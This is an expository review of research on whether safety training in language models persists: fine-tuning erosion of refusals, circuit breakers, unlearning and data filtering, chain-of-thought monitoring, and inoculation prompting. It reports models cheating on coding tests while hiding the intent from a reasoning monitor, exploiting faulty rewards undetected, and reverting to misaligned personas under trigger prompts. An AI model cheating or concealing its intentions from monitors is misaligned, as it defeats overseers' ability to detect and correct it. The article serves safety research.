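Before fine-tuning, Cao and colleagues had trained linear probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. One set read the activations at the last token of the request, and another read them at the last token before the reply. The researchers then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models and measured the separation between the two kinds of request:

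d′ = (average score for harmful requests − average score for harmless requests) / standard deviation

In models with weakened refusals, the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request was typically 103% of its original size. Even a model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests distinguished them from harmless ones almost perfectly. Just before the reply, models with weakened refusals kept only 38% of the separation, while models that still refused kept 87%. The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

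Models with weakened refusals kept less of the separation at the end of the request, 84%, when the requests came from other collections. Some of the change just before the reply seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning, since a probe for the length of the request also lost accuracy there. As with any probe, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Still, these models had clearly not lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

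Guo and colleagues found more direct evidence that the capacity to refuse survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting each reply with an apology also reduced harmful answers without changing the weights, from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama with extra safety training and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. Refusal training can therefore leave a harmful ability in place, as fine-tuning can leave the ability to refuse, because both change which response the model gives more than what it can do.

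### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

If safety depends heavily on the first few tokens, protecting those tokens should help. Qi and colleagues tested this with a method that multiplies each token's influence on training by a weight:

weight = 2σ(β × [ln p_original − ln p_now])

σ is the sigmoid function, also used in linear probes, and β sets how strongly the method resists change. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely as it was in the original model, a β of 2 gives a weight of about 0.02, so training has almost no further effect on that token. With β at 0.1, the weight is 0.89 and training continues almost as usual. Qi and colleagues used high values of β for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the rest.

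Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the protected method, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were nearly as good. After training on harmful examples, the rate was 4.6% with the protected method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. On mathematics problems, where ordinary fine-tuning did little harm to refusals, the protected method lowered accuracy by about 4 points. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose such a method, but someone who has downloaded the weights can choose another.

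*RefusalGuard* (2026) preserves the internal pattern associated with refusal, and it also maintained refusals better than LoRA when models were trained on mathematics. Cao and colleagues propose testing a probe from the original model on every fine-tuned version. Their results suggest that a monitor reading the end of the request would still work after refusals had weakened.

### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

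Refusals are also brittle because they can depend on how a user words a request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's model o3 fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks, but refused when asked for the same information in more suspicious-sounding words.

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer and puts less weight on guessing the user's intentions. It builds on deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules. In the later stage of training, each answer earns a reward:

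reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. For a request with both innocent and dangerous uses, a complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1. General advice without the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, giving 0.6, so training favours this answer. A refusal that explains itself and suggests a safe alternative also counts as helpful.

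Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. Human reviewers rated 87% of the refusal model's answers safe and 90% of the safe-completion model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though its unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. OpenAI also used safe-completion training in GPT-5. Among GPT-5's unsafe answers to questions about dangerous biology, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so the matched pair gives better evidence about the training method.

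*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in research towards responses that offer explanations and safer alternatives. Such responses make a model less dependent on a stock refusal, but they don't solve the loss of safety during fine-tuning. A model that gives general advice about a dangerous subject may still contain the details.

### Disrupting the harmful state

Circuit breakers aim to stop a model from producing harmful text even after it has got past a refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained models on two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. For harmful text, the training penalises any resemblance between the new activations and those of the original model:

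penalty for harmful text = max(0, cosine similarity between old and new activations)

Lindsey also used cosine similarity to look for "aquariums" in Claude's activations. When the cosine similarity is 0, the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, so the model can no longer use them as it did before to continue the harmful text. For harmless text, training penalizes the distance between the old and new activations, which keeps ordinary abilities intact. Because the method targets the activations that produce harmful output, developers don't have to anticipate every prompt that could lead to it.

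Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate of a range of attacks not used in training from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B. Scores for ordinary conversation barely changed. Like Qi and colleagues' remedy, circuit breakers act on harmful processing that has already started, but later tests suggest that they often leave the underlying ability in place.

### Unlearning and relearning

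Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. A model that can't answer questions about a subject may have lost the knowledge, or a change in its weights may only be blocking the model from using it. To find out which, researchers fine-tune the model on the subject and see how quickly its performance returns. Siddiqui and colleagues point to evidence that unlearning often leaves traces from which the knowledge can re-emerge, sometimes by accident.

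O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that fine-tuning could undo existing methods of this kind within a few hundred steps. They also applied circuit breakers to a model that had learned about dangerous biology, which made it much worse at answering questions on the subject. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly restored its accuracy. These articles were not meant to teach the model about biological threats, so it must have kept the knowledge throughout.

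### Never learning it in the first place

O'Brien and colleagues instead tested filtering the training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. A program searched every document for terms related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8 to 9% of all documents. A milder filter, for the last stage of training, sent such documents to a classifier that decided whether to remove them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

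The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on general tests but scored at chance on one version of a test about dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues used questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and they removed those that a model could answer by spotting patterns in the options. In the original test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. Fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biology texts, or about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood.

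When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breakers helped, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who could both retrain the model and supply the information. Filtering also seems to suit knowledge better than behaviour, because a model needs information to describe a laboratory procedure but doesn't need any particular fact to be rude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering can also interfere with refusal training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites two studies in which models trained with less exposure to harmful material were harder to teach to refuse correctly.

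How long the effects of filtering last depends a good deal on the subject and the test. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning could reverse them fairly easily in models of protein sequences. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Learning to predict medical prose is probably easier than learning to answer specialised questions, which may explain much of the difference from O'Brien and colleagues' results.

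Glarou and Jaggi also tried suppressing medical knowledge while the model was still learning everything else. After every 50 ordinary steps on the filtered text, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical text they had removed. In simplified form:

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × ∇L(filtered text)

suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × ∇L(medical text)

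Here L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, η is the step size and c is the suppression strength. An ordinary step makes the text easier to predict, and a suppression step makes it harder. The table gives the results for the largest models.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up with an unfiltered model | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filter out whole documents | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
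| Filter documents, then apply an unlearning method | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filter out individual words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filter documents and suppress during training | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Suppression during training made catching up 20 times as slow and reduced general ability only slightly. Two million tokens is still a small amount of text, but the advantage grew with model size.

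These methods are harder to apply than refusal training because developers must decide what to remove before they train the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers filtered out personal data and sexual content, among other things, but left filters for individual harms to future models.

### Extinction and savings

Psychologists also had to work out whether a response that disappears has been lost permanently. The exposure therapy mentioned earlier relies on extinction, in which a fear fades because the person or animal keeps meeting the feared thing and nothing bad happens. Ivan Pavlov found that an extinguished response could partly return after a rest, with no further training. In experiments by Mark Bouton and others, rats learned to fear a signal that came before a shock in one chamber, then experienced the signal without shocks in a different chamber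 until the fear faded. The fear returned when they went back to the first chamber.

Bouton proposes that extinction leaves most of the original learning in place. The animal also learns that the signal is now safe, but this new learning depends more on the surroundings than the original learning does. Shallow refusal training similarly teaches a new response to harmful requests in the forms that appear in training, and the old response may return when the request or the start of the reply looks different. The effect of time has no counterpart in language models, because a model's weights don't change between training runs. Suppression-induced forgetting differs from extinction because it appears to make the memory itself a little harder to recall.

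The test of relearning is older still. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned them again. He measured what he called savings:

savings = (effort to learn the first time − effort to relearn) / effort to learn the first time

If a list takes 20 minutes to learn and 12 to relearn, the savings are 40%. Ebbinghaus still saved about a third of the effort when he relearned a list after a day, and about a fifth after a month, so he had retained some of it even when he couldn't recite it.

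Savings in a language model can be measured by comparing the training it needs to relearn material with the training needed by a model that never learned it. If a filtered model needs 1,000 steps of fine-tuning to reach 60% on a test and an unlearned model needs 50, the savings are 95%. O'Brien and colleagues' results fit this pattern, because the model with circuit breakers recovered its knowledge far sooner than the filtered models could acquire it. The ten examples that restored refusals may also reflect savings, but measuring them would require knowing how many examples a model without earlier safety training needs.

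Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because it doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rearranged some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its outputs. The rearranged model then relearned more slowly than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the biology texts. The arrangement of a model's weights therefore also affects how fast it learns.

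### Looking for a rebound

The unlearned model in the example shows savings because it gets back to 60% quickly, but it would show rebound only if it scored higher than a model with the same knowledge and the same fine-tuning but no unlearning. Similarly, a rat whose fear returns in the first chamber shows rebound only if it is more afraid than a rat that never went through extinction, and it usually is not.

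In Qi and colleagues' results, Llama 2 answered 68.6% of harmful requests before any safety training and 88.9% after safety training followed by fine-tuning on harmful examples. The increase isn't good evidence of a rebound, because the harmful examples themselves taught the model to comply, and the version without safety training never saw them. A fair test would require fine-tuning both versions on the same examples.

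Guo and colleagues' results come closer to a test for rebound, although the researchers weren't looking for it. They gave some models extra safety training, which reduced harmful answers to zero, and then fine-tuned all the models on the same 100 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered afterwards.

| Model and harmless dataset | No extra safety training | 256 extra safety examples | About 10,000 extra safety examples |
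|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In all four rows, models with 256 extra safety examples ended up answering more harmful requests than models with none, as they would if there were a rebound. But with about 10,000 extra examples, the rate was lower than with none in three of the four rows, and a rebound should probably not vanish with more suppression. The main results are averages of only two training runs. The models in the first column had also had ordinary safety training, so they don't show how a model never trained to refuse would behave. It is also possible that any extra round of training on a small dataset makes a model easier to change. This could be tested by training another group on 256 extra harmless examples instead.

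O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on documents with false information about biological threats, hoping to make the real facts even harder to learn. Instead, these models often scored higher on dangerous biology than filtered models that hadn't seen the documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on the tests. If so, the effect would be more like priming, since the attempt at suppression brought the subject into training. The scores also rose while the false documents were still part of the training, so this was not a return after suppression had ended.

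Glarou and Jaggi's experiment has a better control for rebound, because they compared suppressed models with models that were trained on filtered data but not suppressed. If there had been a rebound, the suppressed models would have predicted medical text better than the others once suppression stopped and fine-tuning on that text began. Instead, they predicted it worse throughout fine-tuning.

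## When training penalises a model's unwanted reasoning

Many models write working notes, which researchers call a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Refusal training changes the answer that users see, but it may not change these notes. Developers often train such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can depend on the answer, the notes or both, so an unwanted idea may disappear from one and stay in the other.

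The notes also affect the answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models and found that a model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less when they held its notes fixed. Developers can also read the notes, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this can reveal misbehaviour far better than checking actions and answers alone.

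### Harmful notes behind a refusal

*TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes a request about evading drug detection. Qwen3-8B set out detailed strategies in its reasoning, then refused in its answer. A version of the model modified to remove its refusals wrote the instructions in both places. The original model's refusal doesn't prevent leakage if anyone can read its reasoning.

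Filters may miss harmful material in a model's reasoning. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that existing moderation tools had F1 scores up to 35.2% lower on reasoning than on answers. Small classifiers that they trained specifically on reasoning reached an F1 of 91.8%.

The Qwen model without refusals also wrote harmful notes, so in this example refusal training seems to have changed the answer and left the notes much as they were. This does not appear to be displacement, in which content moves to another channel, here from the answer to the notes.

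The table shows how these possibilities would differ, using invented counts of harmful texts per 100 requests. The last column shows the counts after the developers have ended the penalty and given every model the same further training.

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmful notes | Harmful answers after the penalty ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Penalty on answers, notes unchanged | 5 | 60 | 60 |
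| Penalty on answers, with displacement | 5 | 75 | 60 |
| Penalty on answers, with rebound | 5 | 60 | 75 |

Displacement happens in a channel the penalty doesn't cover while the penalty is in force, whereas rebound happens in the original channel after the penalty ends. To show either, researchers have to find more harmful content than the unpenalised model produces, which here means more than 60.

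### Penalising the notes themselves

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. A second language model read the first model's written reasoning, and in one version of the training the reward fell if that reasoning stated an intention to cheat. These statements largely disappeared. Some of the cheating stopped as well, but most continued.

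A simple reward shows why this can happen:

reward = (1 if the tests pass) − (1 if the notes state an intention to cheat)

Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.2. Cheating gets a reward of 1, but a penalty of 1 for stating the intention to cheat reduces that to 0. Honest work then gets more reward than stated cheating, but cheating without stating the intention still gets the most.

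If the model could cheat only by writing out a plan first, penalising the plan would stop the cheating too. The penalty's effect therefore depends on whether the model needs to write out its reasoning or merely tends to. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests that training against written reasoning mostly changes the model's tendency to produce it.

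In Baker and colleagues' study, cheating became somewhat less common while the penalty was still in force, so the result isn't a rebound. The penalty mainly harms anyone who relies on the notes to detect cheating. Notes without a stated intention to cheat were fairly good evidence of honest work before the penalty was introduced, but much weaker evidence once it was.

### When only the answer earns a reward

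Leaving the notes out of the score only partly protects them. The same weights produce the notes and the answer, so training on the answer can also change the notes. Drori and colleagues reported this spillover in 2025. Redwood Research's informed guess is that spillover explains much of why Claude models seem to reveal less in their notes than OpenAI's models do, because Claude doesn't sharply separate thinking from answering.

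Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied reasoning notes that were not scored. They trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. In another, the models compared pairs of responses that people had rated equally, and earned more for preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, code earned a reward if it passed some tests and failed others. Control models had the same prompts but correct rewards.

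By the end of training, the models followed the faulty reward in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the controls. Another language model checked the notes for signs of this but flagged only 18% of those cases. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the permitted length, although the notes mainly discussed staying within the limit.

Yan and Hewitt use two measures of how informative the notes are. The simpler one is

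score = share of faulty-reward models' notes flagged × share of control models' notes not flagged

The average score was 0.17, lower than the 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) expected from flagging notes by tossing a coin. The monitor scored so low mainly because it missed most of the models with faulty rewards.

This training didn't reward the models for leaving anything out of their notes. Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models mostly discuss what the prompt asks for and can learn to write long answers without ever discussing length. Badre's warning about people therefore applies to these models too, since a thought's absence from the notes doesn't prove that it was suppressed.

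They address this by describing the reward in the prompt. They collected attempts that had earned different rewards, had a language model guess what the reward favoured, and added the guess that most improved an untrained model's score to the training prompts. The notes became more informative by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. In one coding example, the model wrote in its notes that the task called for a buggy solution. The method requires no prior knowledge of what is wrong with the reward. It makes the unwanted behaviour visible but does not stop it.

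Anwar and Bakker (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, try to repair the notes after the damage. Their extra training increases the mutual information between the notes and the answer, which is

information = H(answer) − H(answer, given the notes)

H is entropy, as in Peng and colleagues' measure of dependence. If an observer thinks a model is equally likely to cheat or not, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the notes raises either probability to 90%, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the notes have supplied 0.53 bits of information. In three test models with degraded notes, the training recovered most or all of what monitors had lost. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behaviour in models whose notes were not degraded.

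### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI has a policy against scoring a model's reasoning notes during reinforcement learning. Anthropic (2025) likewise stated in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had continued not to train on them. In 2026 both companies disclosed that they had accidentally scored such notes during training.

OpenAI found the problem through a new automated check. It affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several faster or smaller models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw no clear loss of information in the notes, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

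According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the scoring program that could see the notes handled 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. OpenAI's evidence was that seeing the notes barely changed the program's scores and that its general measure of how informative the notes are stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis but described a case that these tests could miss. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the program marked down only those, it would penalise about 15 attempts in a million (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake). Over a very large training run, this might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed something of this kind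 at perhaps 3%.

Anthropic's errors affected more of the training. Redwood Research reports that the reward for Claude Mythos Preview had access to the notes in about 8% of training attempts, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that errors in its processes didn't pose significant risks at that model's level of ability, but showed a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models". A news report on Webull says that Anthropic later put the figure for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 2.7% or more, and that new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%.

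Developers can also influence what models write in their notes without scoring the notes. The commentator Zvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a company reads its models' notes and uses what it finds to decide how to train the next models, it will favour models whose notes contain nothing alarming. A company that never acted on the notes would avoid this, but would gain little from reading them.

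### Hiding an emotion

The closest human experiments concern expressive suppression, or hiding the outward signs of an emotion. In 1993, Gross and Levenson showed a disgusting film to 43 men and 42 women. They told some participants to behave so that an observer couldn't tell they were feeling anything. These participants showed less emotion but reported feeling just as much as the others. Their heart rates fell, probably in part because they moved less. They also blinked more and had higher skin conductance and other signs of arousal in the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action.

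In the 1997 study *Hiding feelings*, 180 women watched a sad, a neutral and an amusing film. Half of them hid their reactions and the other half simply watched.

| Measure, compared with women who simply watched | Neutral film | Sad film | Amusing film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outward expression | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Reported amusement | No reported effect | Lower | Lower |
| Sympathetic activation of heart and blood vessels | No effect | Higher | Higher |

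The neutral film is a useful control because if keeping a still face were enough to raise arousal, it should have done so there too. Women who hid their amusement also reported feeling less of it, which complicates the usual summary that hiding a feeling leaves it intact.

The rise in arousal resembles displacement because it appeared during suppression, in a channel the instructions didn't cover, and exceeded the level in the comparison group. But it may come from the effort of holding back a laugh rather than from displaced emotion, since effort alone can raise arousal. A model trained to leave something out of its notes makes no comparable effort.

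The comparison is stronger when it concerns what observers lose. Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003), in *The social consequences of expressive suppression*, had pairs of women who were strangers discuss an upsetting topic. When one woman hid her emotions, communication suffered and her partner's blood pressure rose more. Neither happened when she reduced her emotional response by thinking about the topic differently. Like the partner in this experiment, someone who monitors a model's notes has to judge it from what it reveals.

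People can at least partly hide an expression as soon as they are asked to, but OpenAI reported in 2026 that reasoning models struggle to control their written reasoning on request. Prompting is therefore a weak way to change what that reasoning reveals, and training is the greater concern.

### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, developers ask the model for the unwanted behaviour during training instead of penalising it, then leave the request out when people use the model.

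Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a harmless example. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, but wanted it to learn only the capitals. Ordinary training taught it both. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English and often still used capitals.

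They also tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may begin to praise dictators. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this wider misbehaviour for three datasets. The model still learned to write insecure code, even without the prompt.

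Tan and colleagues propose that the request makes the training examples less surprising. The size of each adjustment depends on how far the model's prediction was from the example. With the loss used in refusal training, the push on the correct token's raw score is

push = 1 − p

where p is the probability that the model already gave that token. If a model has a 1% chance of starting in Spanish, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. With the instruction to speak Spanish, p might be 90% and the push only 0.10. The model has less need to change how it responds in general.

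Two experiments support this account. In one, a prompt that mentioned writing code but not flaws didn't prevent emergent misalignment, so an extra sentence alone isn't enough. In the other, Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, though a similar prompt about Alice, who used capital letters, was less effective.

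Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic comments and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. The method reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings and mostly preserved the skill they wanted to teach. In the coding test, every training example was a solution that passed one visible test without solving the problem. Qwen 2 still wrote more correct solutions after training than before with two of the four prompts they tried.

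Prompts that produced more of the behaviour before training generally prevented it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts made Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still worked. They may have made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear.

Inoculation can be fragile. One prompt told the model to behave as if the user's solution was right, and changing "behave" to "respond" made the prompt much less effective against flattery. Developers also have to know in advance which behaviour to request, and longer training may weaken the protection. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation increased the unwanted behaviour when a user explicitly asked for it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the model's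 existing safeguards led it to refuse the request.

Both 2025 papers used prewritten examples. Anthropic tested the method in reinforcement learning on models that had learned to cheat for rewards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic began using it to train Claude. Ordinary safety training had eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

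### When the request returns

Dubiński and colleagues looked for contexts that would bring inoculated behaviour back. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format, which the tests below also used. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

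| Model | Prompt during the test | Gives its name as Hitler | Misaligned answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not inoculated | None | 31% | 11% |
| Inoculated | None | At most 1% in seven of ten models | 6% |
| Inoculated | The inoculation prompt | Nearly 100% | 13% |

The rise from 31% to nearly 100% is not clear evidence of a rebound, because these rows differ in two ways. The last model had both the inoculation and a prompt that invites unexpected characters. A fair test would compare it with an uninoculated model under the same prompt, and Dubiński and colleagues found no consistent pattern in such models across their prompts. The result is closer to the return of fear in Bouton's rats when they went back to the chamber where they had learned it.

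Some of the other triggers were harder to predict. "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" both brought the persona back in some models. The second prompt mentions the behaviour it forbids. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used an invented word in the request, also found that a negated request often still brought out misbehaviour. Describing the setting as a quarantine raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

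*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a model's activations just before it replied to a prompt with its activations under the inoculation prompt. The more similar the two were, the more of the behaviour returned, and this similarity predicted the return better than the prompt's text alone did. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

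Other ways of reducing emergent misalignment have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. The model almost never gave misaligned answers in standard tests, but gave them 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted like code.

Developers can reduce this leakage. With the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on deliberately wrong answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including reasoning in the training examples lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that adding the inoculation prompt to only some of the examples reduced leakage on average and preserved more of the wanted behaviour, though not in every setup.

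### Acceptance, reappraisal or blocking

Like acceptance-based therapy, which encourages people to let unwanted thoughts come without fighting them, inoculation prompting doesn't punish unwanted behaviour when it appears. But the therapy helps people live with thoughts they already have, while inoculation is meant to stop a model from acquiring a general habit. The model also has to practise the behaviour in every inoculated example, whereas a therapist doesn't ask a patient to act on an intrusive thought of violence.

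Reappraisal is a somewhat better match. Gross (2002) defines it as changing how we think about a situation to reduce its emotional impact, and contrasts it with suppressing the expression of emotion. An inoculation prompt similarly changes what the same response means, because bad code that a user requested doesn't suggest that its writer is malicious. Still, the surprise account doesn't require the model to interpret anything.

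The best parallel may be an effect in animal learning called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin described in the 1960s. Rats first learn that a noise predicts a shock. The experimenter then presents the noise and a light together before each shock, and the rats learn little about the light, because the noise has already told them what is coming. A standard model of such learning is

change in association = learning rate × (outcome − what all the signals together predict)

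If the outcome counts as 1 and the noise already predicts 0.9 of it, the light can gain only 0.1. The noise acts like the inoculation prompt, and the light like the ordinary parts of a conversation. Tan and colleagues' experiment with Bob has the same two stages. It is also unsurprising under blocking that the behaviour returns, since a rat that learned little about the light still fears the noise.
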